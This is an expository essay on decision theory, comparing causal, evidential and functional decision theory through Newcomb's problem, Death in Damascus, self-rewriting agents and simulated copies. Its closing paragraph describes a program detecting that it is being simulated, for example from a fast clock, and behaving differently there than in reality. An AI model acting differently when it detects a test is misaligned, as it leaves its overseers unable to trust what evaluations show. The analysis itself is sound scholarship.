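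An agent that plans ahead can foresee that it will sell the bet at a loss, and so decline to buy it. This defence doesn't work against an earlier version of Demski's argument. Suppose a causal agent in Death in Damascus goes to each city with probability 0.5, and Death foresees its act perfectly. As part of its choice, the agent can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It evaluates each city as if it had an even chance of surviving, so it expects to gain 0.5 from the bet. Once it has acted, but before it learns anything else, someone offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. It now expects to die, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and the agent has lost 0.5. Foreseeing the second offer gives it no reason to refuse the first bet, because the offer comes whether or not it takes that bet.

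Causal decision theorists can also object that a rational agent knows which act it will perform. If its credence in one-boxing is one in a million, the first bet is worth only about 98 cents, and if its credence is zero, the bet is worth nothing. Demski accepts this, so a causal agent that is certain it will two-box is safe in Newcomb's problem. But he replies that the causal and evidential values must still agree for the act the agent performs. A causal agent violates this condition in Death in Damascus if Death can foresee its act. With the payoffs used earlier, it values both cities at 45 at its resting point, although their evidential values are 0 and 10.

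Another objection concerns agents that perform an act only through forced exploration. A commenter pointed out that such an agent doesn't choose its exploratory acts, so it may not get to sell the bet when one occurs. The bet is void when the agent's intended act goes through, but the agent doesn't face a sure loss, because the bet had value in the other cases. Demski answered that CDT is meant to advise every agent, including those that explore, and would still advise this one to sell. His answer may count against CDT as a standard of rationality, but the commenter is right that the bookmaker doesn't necessarily profit from the program.

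Another problem, raised by Spohn, is that bets on the agent's own acts can change what it does. A bet large enough to make an unattractive act worthwhile would also change what choosing that act reveals. Demski responds by keeping the stakes smaller than the differences between the acts. This usually works, but the stakes must be very small when two acts are nearly tied, and in Death in Damascus the acts are exactly tied at the resting point, so no stake is small enough.

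Demski concludes from the betting argument that causal values should match evidential ones for any act the agent might really perform. He doesn't take it to show that EDT is better. A causal agent that randomises in Death in Damascus meets this condition if Death can't foresee the result, so the bookmaker has no difference between the two values to exploit.

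## Fixing the time of the decision and what counts as past

Demski's bookmaker profits because the agent values the same bet differently at two times. Informal statements of CDT leave out such complications and describe an agent that acts now, with the past fixed. A program that acts many times needs a time index to define "now" and a list of what to hold constant when it evaluates an act.

### A causal agent that acts repeatedly

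Everitt and colleagues construct an agent for which both the time of the decision and what counts as past are fixed. At each time step, the agent chooses an act and receives an observation, which has some utility. Its history is everything it has done and observed so far. A hidden state, s, which the agent never observes directly, may influence both its acts and its observations. The agent maximises its total utility over a fixed number of steps.

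Its world model repeats the earlier three-variable graph at every step:

P(s and history) = P(s) × product over steps i of [P(act i given s and earlier history) × P(observation i given s, earlier history and act i)]

The model's arrows point forward in time, so each act and observation can influence everything after it. The model includes the agent's own acts, and Everitt and colleagues require every act to have a positive probability under every hidden state, because an agent can't condition on an act it considers impossible. The causal agent can evaluate an act without this requirement, since do(a) deletes the model's rule for that act, but needs it one step later, when it conditions on a history that includes the act.

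Under this requirement, the model can never assign probability 1 to an action, so it never exactly matches the agent's deterministic policy. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent. In their version of Newcomb's problem, however, the model gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5, although the causal agent never one-boxes. The agent therefore overvalues the game, as did the earlier program that fixed p at 0.5.

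The value of an act includes the utility of the next observation and of everything that follows:

V(history, a) = sum over observations e of P(e given history and do(a)) × [U(e) + V(new history, next act)]

P(e given history and do(a)) = sum over s of P(s given history) × P(e given s, history and a)

The program works backwards. It finds the best final act for every possible history, uses those acts to value the options one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The agent therefore never plans an act that it would later refuse. An agent that always looked a fixed number of steps ahead, instead of to a fixed end, could keep changing its plans.

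A designer might prefer to intervene on the agent's whole remaining policy instead of only on its next act. Everitt and colleagues prove that both interventions give the same probabilities for the next observation. Intervening on the later acts removes the rules that would have chosen them, and the probabilities of the later observations add up to 1 and drop out of the calculation. An intervention is not evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on a later act cannot change the probability of an earlier observation.

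An evidential agent does have two options here: it can use only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, or its whole policy. These can lead to different choices because what it would do later can also be evidence about that state. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, half of all agents have a parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. A doctor can remove it at a loss of 4. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1, and infected agents pet kittens more often. If an evidential agent uses only its next act as evidence, skipping the doctor has an expected utility of −4.3, which is worse than losing 4, so it sees the doctor. If it uses its whole policy, that it would not pet a kitten suggests that it is healthy. Skipping the doctor then has an expected utility of −3.5, so the agent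 doesn't go.

The second result depends on a detail of the calculation, in which an agent that meets no kitten still makes a meaningless second choice with even odds. Conditioning on that choice halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, and the agent is infected in all of those histories. Without the meaningless choice, skipping the doctor is worth −5.1, and both evidential agents see the doctor.

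Everitt and colleagues implemented all three agents:

| Problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent using its next act | Evidential agent using its whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Signs, takes one box | Refuses, takes one box | Refuses, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Doesn't care about looking, takes both boxes | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box |
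| Parasite | Pets the kitten | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it |
| Parasite with a doctor | Sees the doctor, would pet a kitten | Sees the doctor, wouldn't pet a kitten | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet a kitten |

In the third problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, it prefers both boxes. The agent that uses only its next act as evidence assigns a value of $501,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking, so it would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. The agent that uses its whole policy as evidence assigns only $11,000 to looking, because its plan to take both boxes is already evidence that the opaque box is empty.

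### When an act becomes part of the past

The recursive formula treats an act as an intervention for only one step. At the next step, the act is part of the history, and P(s given history) counts it as evidence. Suppose the agent chooses its boxes at step 1 but receives the money at step 2. The value of its choice then comes entirely from step 2, where the formula conditions on that choice. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, so a short delay in payment makes an agent meant to follow causal decision theory take one box. The problems in the table don't show this error because in each of them the choice correlated with the hidden state pays off immediately.

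A programmer can repair the formula by calculating P(s given history) once, at the time of the decision, and using it for the whole plan. As it evaluates the plan, the program updates those credences on the expected observations but not on the acts the plan specifies. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, no matter how late the money arrives.

The agent's actual credences at step 2 must also agree with the plan. With the model described above, the agent values two-boxing at $501,000 when it chooses, but afterwards it would sell its winnings for anything over $11,000. The fault is in the model's rule for the agent's own acts. If the model had correctly predicted two-boxing, the agent would have valued it at about $11,000 at both times.

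### Signing a contract before the prediction

The contract in the table costs $300,000 and commits the agent to paying $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent can sign before the predictor makes its forecast, signing causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing and fill the box. The causal values are:

| | Take one box | Take two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $700,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse | $500,000 | $501,000 |

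The causal agent signs and then takes one box, because the penalty exceeds the extra $1,000. If someone offers the same contract after the forecast, signing can't affect what is in the box. If p is the agent's credence that the box is full, signing is worth at most p × $1,000,000 − $300,000 and refusing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent refuses whatever p is. The evidential agents refuse even the early contract, because they expect $990,000 from one-boxing without it.

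The most the causal agent will pay for the early contract depends on what it predicts it will choose. With p = 0.5, it would pay up to $499,000. If it correctly expected to take both boxes without a contract, p would be 0.01 and it would pay up to $989,000.

### Choosing what the hidden state contains

The formula for do(a) leaves the hidden state's probabilities unchanged, so the programmer decides what the agent holds constant by choosing what to put in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show how much this choice matters. One can rewrite any of their world models to have only one possible hidden state, replacing the lost uncertainty with chance in the environment, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations.

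In the original model of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is "full" or "empty", and the state and the act determine the payoff. In the rewritten model, an agent that takes one box receives $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, and an agent that takes both receives $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. This model has no uncertain state for do(a) to hold constant, so P(e given do(a)) equals P(e given a), and the causal agent takes one box. The evidential agents behave the same with either model because they use only the probabilities of acts and observations.

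A program that learned its model from records of acts and observations could therefore end up with either version, and more such records wouldn't show which was right. A causal decision theorist would choose the original because the money was either in the box or not before the agent chose, but the probabilities don't include that fact. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of version to the modeller and say that finding a general principle for it is an open question.

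They also admit that none of their agents fully models itself. The world model has probabilities for the agent's acts but doesn't contain the program that computes them. If the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, its opponent defects exactly when the agent does. Their graphs omit this connection because it is logical, not causal.

### Deciding before acting

In Everitt and colleagues' time steps, deciding and acting are a single event. Spohn (2012), who had defended two-boxing since 1976, separates them in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* and concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box. His "reflexive" models contain a node for the act and another for the decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and resulting intention that cause the act.

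He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A scanner reads your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. If you make the decision at noon, you have no reason to drink, because the scanner has already read your intention. If you make it before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so deciding to drink is worth the illness.

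Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure, with the decision situation causing both the act and the prediction. Intervening on the act doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Intervening on the decision also changes the prediction, so with a 99% accurate predictor, deciding on one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for deciding on two. In Eells's graph, the decision doesn't influence the prediction, so two-boxing is better.

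Removing the decision node from Spohn's graph leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn interprets this arrow as a trace of the decision node, the common cause of the act and the prediction, rather than as backward causation. His rule for simplifying the graph points such arrows away from the act, even when the other event came first, because do(a) would delete any arrow pointing towards the act.

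Spohn considers this a version of CDT because every arrow in the full graph represents ordinary causation. He doesn't let other correlations influence the choice, so he still advises smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

The argument requires the agent to decide before the prediction is made and not to reopen the question afterwards. This fits the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem people may first hear about the boxes when they are standing in front of them. Spohn replies that they may have been committed all along, just as someone can have a settled belief about whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

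Neal objects that people can change their minds when they reconsider a view. In his statement of the problem, participants have ample time to think after the boxes are filled. He considers this crucial because thinking before the boxes are filled might influence the prediction, and CDT and EDT might then agree. He argues separately for one-boxing when the predictor simulates the participant.

Neal is right about people who can still change their minds. For a program, the code determines when the decision happens. Suppose a planner writes "one box" to memory at 9:00, the predictor reads the memory at 9:05, and the robot's arm moves at 9:10. If nothing can change the stored plan, the program decided at 9:00, and the prediction was an effect of its decision. If the planner runs again at 9:10, that run is a new decision, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. A predictor that has read the code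 will know that the planner will run again.

Spohn's idea of an unnoticed commitment is less convincing for a program that never considered the boxes before the predictor examined it. The program's code may already have determined its answer, but the programmer, not the program, chose that code.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

A causal agent that can edit its own code doesn't need a contract to bind its later choices. Suppose that at noon on Monday it can replace its decision procedure without penalty, and it expects to play many games like Newcomb's problem. Some of the predictors will examine its code after noon, and others already have.

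If a predictor examines the code after noon, the rewriting affects its forecast. A procedure that takes one box is then worth $990,000 per game, compared with $11,000 for one that takes both. If the predictor examined the code before noon, the rewriting can't change the forecast, so a procedure that takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more. An agent following CDT therefore installs a successor that takes one box when the predictor examines the code after noon and both boxes when it examined the code before.

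The successor's rule permanently refers to noon on Monday, so the successor doesn't one-box in every case. Ten years later, it will still take both boxes if the predictor relied on a scan from Monday morning. A good predictor will have foreseen this from the scan and left the opaque box empty. If the agent had rewritten itself on Sunday, its successor would have taken one box in the same game and probably found the million. Two agents with the same original code and the same goals can therefore behave differently forever because one could rewrite itself a day earlier.

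Some predictors may have examined the agent both before and after it rewrote itself. For these predictors, Sjölander's threshold applies. The successor should take one box if installing a one-boxing rule raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, so even a small influence after noon is enough.

Causal decision theory can recommend its own replacement without contradiction, because installing a procedure and taking a box are different acts with different effects, just as signing the early contract is different from taking a box. But an agent that follows CDT can still do badly if it gets access to its code too late. Suppose a rival irrevocably programs itself on Monday morning to attack unless the agent surrenders nearly all its resources. The successor treats this commitment as fixed, so it surrenders them if that is better than being attacked. The rival may have made the threat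 because it foresaw this. An agent that had committed itself on Sunday to refusing could have made the threat pointless. The example requires a rival that can predict the agent and make its own commitment credible, but both are easier between programs that can read each other's code.

### When the laws and the past determine the act

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together determine what the agent does, so the agent can't consistently hold both constant while it considers a different act. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga used this to construct a dilemma for CDT. Fusco (2023) presents the dilemma and tries to answer it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

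Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent is 99% sure is true. Let H describe all the initial conditions under which D implies that the agent will raise its hand. The agent faces two problems:

| | Raise the hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the laws | Wins a prize if D is true | Wins the same prize if D is false |
| Newcomb's problem about the past | $1,000,000 if H is true, otherwise nothing | The same, plus $1,000 |

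It seems the agent should raise its hand in the first problem, since D is almost certainly true. Under CDT, the agent should keep its hand down in the second, because it has no influence on H. Elga proves that if combinations D rules out always have probability zero, no single set of causal probabilities supports both choices.

The program can hold the probability of H constant at some value p. If the agent then raises its hand, D can be true only when H is true, so the probability of D is at most p. If it keeps its hand down, D can be true only when H is false, so D is false with probability at least p. Keeping the hand down is therefore at least as good in the first problem, whatever p is. If the program instead holds the probability of D constant at 0.99, the probability of H is at least 0.99 when the agent raises its hand and at most 0.01 when it keeps its hand down. The agent should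 then raise its hand in the second problem, which amounts to one-boxing.

Fusco replies that Elga's proof uses the same credences for both problems, whereas an agent revises its act credences after it learns what the prizes are. In her example, someone is initially 75% sure of staying in Hoboken instead of going to Secaucus. In one problem, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast Secaucus. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and leaving $3.75, so the person becomes increasingly sure of staying, and stays. In the other, the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if it forecast Hoboken, and there is $5 to collect in Secaucus whatever the forecast was. Leaving is therefore better by $5, so the person starts with the same credences but becomes sure of leaving, and leaves.

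This is a good account of the New Jersey problems, but it doesn't work for the bet on the laws. The short argument holds for every p, so revising p can't make raising the hand better while the agent holds H constant and treats the forbidden combinations as impossible. Fusco compares D to an acquaintance who is good at predicting you. If you did the opposite of what the acquaintance forecast, she would still have made that forecast, whereas if you did the opposite of what D implies, D would be false and the bet against it would win.

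Fusco also discusses a reply by Joyce, that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible, so the agent has no real choice and should decide as though D were false. On this view, the agent should keep its hand down in the second problem, but in the first it would have to bet against a theory it is 99% sure of.

A program with a causal graph can make both intuitive choices by dropping Elga's assumption about forbidden combinations. If D and H are variables upstream of the act, do(a) deletes the rule that connects them to the act and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The probability of D stays at 0.99, so raising the hand is better in the first problem. The probability of H also stays the same, so keeping the hand down is better in the second. However, the program then gives positive probability to combinations that are impossible according to its own information, and the programmer has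 to specify payoffs for them.

Many philosophers would be unwilling to accept that. An agent that knows its own code already accepts it whenever it applies do(a) to an act that the code rules out. A program can face this dilemma even if physics isn't deterministic, because its code can play the role of D and its input the role of H. A bet on which version of the code it is running therefore has the same structure.

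### Information from the future

In Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, "foreknowledge" means knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause, such as a reliable oracle might provide. Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, but some of his cases show that a program shouldn't treat everything that happened earlier as part of the fixed past.

Suppose Santa has left two wrapped gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have to put a sticker on one of them, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. CDT should hold Santa's choice fixed and allow the oracle's statement to change, because the statement is an effect of where you put the sticker. Where you put the sticker then makes no difference to what the gifts contain, so you have no reason to prefer either gift. If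 you held the statement fixed instead, putting the sticker on your own gift would seem to determine that Santa gave you the toy. The statement also came before your act and may have influenced it, so your act lies in its own causal past.

The result depends on whether the program updates on the oracle's statement before or after intervening on the act. CDT updates first, so if the four combinations of toy and sticker were equally likely beforehand, you have a 0.5 chance of the toy wherever you put the sticker. Christopher Hitchcock proposed intervening first, which makes the probability of getting the toy 1 if you put the sticker on your own gift and 0 if you put it on your sister's. Gallow rejects this for the usual causal reason, that the sticker changes what you should believe about the gift but not what is inside it.

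A program should also hold constant some events that happen after the decision. In another case, you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says that it will land tails. If the program uses the coin's objective chance of heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and the program accepts a bet that the oracle has said will lose. Betting has no influence on the coin, so Gallow holds the result fixed even though the toss hasn't happened. The bet is then worth −$50. A program should therefore use the arrows in its causal graph, not the times of events, to decide what to hold constant.

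When the act does influence the foretold event, the agent's act credences matter again. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white one, which lands tails two thirds of the time. With the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. With the white coin, nothing is at stake. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Let q be your credence that you will flip the black coin. If you do flip it, you lose $90. If you flip the white one, the oracle's statement was about that coin, and flipping the black one would have been worth an average of $30. So:

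CDT value of the black coin = −$90 × q + $30 × (1 − q) = $30 − $120 × q

The white coin is worth 0, so CDT favours black when q is below 0.25 and white when it is above. Gallow argues that you know only that the coin you actually flip will land tails, so you can't justify choosing white by saying that the coin will land tails whatever you do. He thinks it is a defect of CDT that its advice depends on q, but the same defect appears in Death in Damascus.

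The opposite pattern appears when a pauper can spend his savings on armour before a battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 10% chance without it, and the oracle says that he will survive. If his life is worth 10 to him and his savings 1, buying is worth 9 + q and not buying is worth 11 − 9q, where q is his credence that he will buy. He should buy if q is above 0.2 and save his money if it is below. Either choice therefore looks right to him once he is confident he will make it, since he thinks the armour will probably save him if he expects to buy it and that he will survive without it if he doesn't.

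An oracle can also foretell the act itself. Suppose it says that you will take $1 when you could take $100. Gallow says you should take the $100, because the prophecy doesn't change what either choice would give you. As you reach for the $100, you should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what it said. A program can reach that conclusion only if its credence in the prophecy started below 1.

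## Fixing which events count as the agent's own act

A program can use a causal graph to work out what to hold constant only after someone has marked which event the program is choosing. For a person, that event is normally a movement of her own body. But a program can run on several machines at once, and a predictor may have run a copy of it earlier, so several physical events can come from the same calculation.

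### One maximiser, two models

Some programmers think this difficulty disappears when the agent is software, because a formula has no "self" in it unless the programmer adds one. For example, one controller could drive two robot arms wired in parallel, or two identical controllers receiving identical inputs could drive one arm each. The program and the movements are the same in both cases, so an engineer can treat the number of controllers as a hardware detail.

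One can treat the predictor in Newcomb's problem in the same way, as a second device that the program's output drives. The maximiser below accepts any model of the world:

```
choose(model):
    for each act a, compute the average payoff under model(a)
    return the act with the highest average

linked_model(a):
    the forecast is a with probability 0.99, otherwise the other act
    return the payoff of a, given that forecast

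fixed_model(a):
    the forecast is "one box" with probability p, whatever a is
    return the payoff of a, given that forecast
```

With the linked model, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000, so the program takes one. With the fixed model, taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so the same program takes both.

The example shows that an instruction to maximise expected payoff doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, and that a program can take one box without representing any signal that travels backwards in time. It doesn't show which model is the right one to pass to the maximiser, which is all that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. Two-boxers will object that the linked model makes the contents of a box depend on a later movement of the robot's arm, and one-boxers will object that the fixed model ignores what the programmer knows about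 the predictor.

The number of controllers also matters when a technician forces a controller's output. If a single controller drives both arms, both arms move, but if each arm has its own controller and she forces only one, only that arm moves. The usual reading of do(a) treats a choice like the technician's interference with one machine. But when the program reaches a decision, nobody interferes with either controller, and both arms carry out the decision. A designer has to specify whether a choice is more like interference with one controller or more like a decision that both arms carry out.

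### One physical event

The standard option represents the act as one physical event, the output of one machine at one time. Even this event can be hard to identify. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that the boundary between agent and environment becomes unclear if the agent spreads itself over several computers.

The paper shows what follows from the standard option when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact, deterministic copy of itself. The payoffs are those of the earlier game against a copy: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 to 0 in favour of a lone defector. The copy's act is a separate node, so an intervention on the agent's own act leaves the copy's probability of cooperating at some fixed p:

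CDT value of cooperating = 2p

CDT value of defecting = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 for every p. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2.

Many decision theorists accept this result. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* rejects it, but concedes that CDT is right to advise a programmer who can edit one copy after the copying to make that copy defect. A programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. The disagreement is about which programmer's position an agent is in when it deliberates during the game.

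The problem also arises when the copy is inexact. If the other player matches the agent's act 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The paper suggests that an AI system could play such a game with its programmers, who know how it works.

Neal defends defection between people who merely resemble each other. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each can defect by secretly replacing that payment with $1,000 to herself. Alice's choice is some evidence about Sue's, because similar upbringings or educations may have influenced both. But Sue's choice is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type, so it isn't a prediction of Alice in particular. If embezzlers from the same population are paired at random, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on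 average than defectors.

Alice's own choice also becomes weak evidence quite quickly as she learns what similar people chose. If she knows of 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated, her own cooperation raises her estimate of the probability that Sue will cooperate by slightly less than 0.0005. That increase is too small for even EDT to recommend cooperation.

This is a good argument about strangers with a common background, but exact copies are different. If every program always plays against its own copy, cooperators never meet defectors, so cooperators average 2 and defectors average 1. A causal decision theorist can still say that an agent has no control over which kind of copy it faces, but someone who thinks the agent's decision is also the copy's decision will deny this.

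### Every place the algorithm runs

Functional decision theory (FDT) represents that denial in the graph. An agent following FDT chooses the output of its decision algorithm that would have the best results, counting the results everywhere that output is computed. *Functional Decision Theory* compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both display 7336. If we imagine the sum coming to something else, we should imagine both displays changing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly concludes that an agent that controls its function's output also controls what its twin does, since both run the same function.

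FDT uses Pearl's procedure but intervenes on a different node. The programmer adds a variable for the output of the agent's algorithm and draws arrows from it to the physical act and to the forecast. Intervening on this variable changes both, so in Newcomb's problem the two acts have the same values as in the linked model. The agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy. EDT makes the same choices, but FDT doesn't follow every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the algorithm to the lesion, so the agent smokes. Spohn's method for one-boxing also intervenes upstream of the act, but it requires the decision to come before the forecast, whereas FDT applies even if the agent first hears of the boxes afterwards.

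A program can have a variable for its own output without having computed that output. A standard technique lets the program contain a description of its own code, and the variable stands for whatever that code returns on the current input. The variable's name includes the input, so an agent that observes something different intervenes on a different variable instead of updating its beliefs in the usual way.

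This produces FDT's strangest recommendations. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent treats its response to a full box as something the predictor has already worked out. If it would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, its values are:

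One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent therefore turns down the $1,000 even though it can see the million. Both averages include cases in which the box is empty, but the agent can see that it is full. *Functional Decision Theory* defends the choice on the grounds that agents who make it usually find a full box, while agents who take the extra $1,000 usually find an empty one.

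The paper gives the same answer about blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, a CDT agent pays. An FDT agent reasons that she would always start the program if it were going to pay, but would start it only by mistake if it were going to refuse. If she wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, refusing loses an average of $900, which is less than the $1,000 lost by paying. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even when she has made that mistake and refusing loses the $1,000,000.

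FDT also removes the instability in Death in Damascus. It values each city as EDT does, so the agent stays in Damascus. A CDT agent makes a worse mistake if Death is a perfect predictor and someone offers a truly random coin for $1. The coin would raise the agent's chance of surviving from zero to one half. But CDT holds Death's location fixed, so one of the cities already seems to offer at least an even chance, and the agent doesn't buy the coin. This is a strong objection to using a physical node alone, since the agent itself believes that it will die without the coin.

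### What counts as the same algorithm

A programmer who wants to use FDT has to draw a graph whose arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. *Functional Decision Theory* states that nobody knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment, and calls this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

Part of the difficulty is that the output of a deterministic program follows from its code, so asking what would happen if the code returned something else is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved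 conjecture were false, but those mathematicians don't yet know whether it is false. When an agent that has worked out its own output considers a different one, it reasons from a claim it can refute, which is how the proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong.

The other part is deciding which machines run the algorithm. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, and that FDT's advice is therefore indeterminate. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing your algorithm would also change your brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of you. It asks the same question about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two successive versions of a language model.

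To see how much depends on the answer, let s be the probability that the other program's output would change along with the agent's. Otherwise, the other program does whatever it was going to do anyway. Then:

Gain from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma = s × 1 − (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 1

Gain from one-boxing in Newcomb's problem = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The agent should cooperate if s is above 0.5 and take one box if s is above 0.001. If the agent's act is a single physical node, s is 0. For an exact copy with the same inputs, FDT sets s to 1. There is no accepted method for calculating s for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Observing how often their outputs agree isn't enough, because two programs can agree for reasons that FDT is supposed to ignore, like the common cause of smoking and cancer in the lesion problem.

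A designer could set s to 1 for identical programs and 0 for all others, but editing one line of either program could then reverse the advice. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects to such discontinuities. It also argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For instance, a predictor that uses only school records doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm.

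One can defend FDT by treating logical dependence as a matter of judgement, like the prior probabilities that every Bayesian agent needs. This is a reasonable way to get a program running, but it gives the programmer another free choice, and evidence will correct a bad prior more readily than a bad guess about what would follow from a mathematical impossibility. FDT is easiest to defend in cases of exact copies that receive the same input, because the definition of an algorithm matters least there.

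### Not knowing which instance one is

An agent can also give weight to the predictor's copy while counting only one physical event as its own act. If the predictor simulates the agent, there are two such events, and the agent may not know which is its own. Its choice then affects either the forecast or the boxes actually taken, but not both.

Neal uses this idea to defend CDT. He first argues that ordinary predictors leave its advice unchanged. His example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor might reach 80% accuracy from church lists, library records or even bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these the predictor uses or how it is connected to her choice. But whatever the details are, she would see that taking two boxes is better if she knew them, so she should take two boxes without knowing them. An evidential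 decision theorist would dispute the last step, since the participant's choice is evidence about the forecast only while she lacks the details.

Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because some people's choices depend on whether a memory happens to come back to them or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a system does and not in what it is made of. The simulated participant would then be conscious, and she could not tell from her thoughts that she isn't the real one.

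The table gives the money that the real participant ends up with:

| | You are real, simulation takes one | You are real, simulation takes two | You are simulated, real participant takes one | You are simulated, real participant takes two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

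The gain depends on which instance you are but not on what the other one does. If w is your credence that you are the simulation, and you care about the real participant's money in either case, then:

Causal gain from one-boxing = w × $1,000,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000

This is positive when w exceeds 1/1,001. Neal gives the two possibilities equal credence, so one-boxing is better by $499,500, and CDT recommends it. Unlike the values in earlier versions of Newcomb's problem, this figure doesn't depend on the agent's act credences, so the program's calculation isn't circular.

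The threshold can be even lower if one simulation determines many forecasts. Suppose a predictor simulates a program once and uses the result to fill boxes for a million real copies. Each agent's credence that it is the simulation is then about one in a million, but the simulation's choice determines what goes in a million boxes. An agent that cares about the copies' total winnings still gains about $999,000 on average by taking one box.

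The result depends on what the simulated agent values. If it cares nothing for the real participant, its choice affects nothing it values, so it should choose as though it were real, and CDT again recommends two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a person, whose simulated thoughts would be nearly identical to her real ones. In a program, it depends on the utility function. A program whose utility function counts the money in a certain bank account has the same goal in both runs, whereas one whose utility function counts the reward its own process receives may not. If the simulated agent values the real one's money at 1% of its face value, w has to exceed 1/11 for CDT to recommend one box.

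One can object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that one can read the problem this way, but replies that a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor would then be impossible, so intuitions about such predictors couldn't count against CDT. This reply is fair for human participants, if he is right that only a simulation could be so accurate. It is less useful for programs, because a predictor might prove from the source code what a program will do without running it. A CDT agent that knew this would take both boxes.

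*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious participant knows she isn't the simulation. Neal agrees that two-boxing would then be right. A program's designer can largely avoid this question by asking instead whether the program receives any input that differs between the two runs. If it can detect the simulator, perhaps from a clock that runs too fast, it will take one box in the simulation and two in reality, and collect $1,001,000. If it can't, its code has to give the same answer in both runs.

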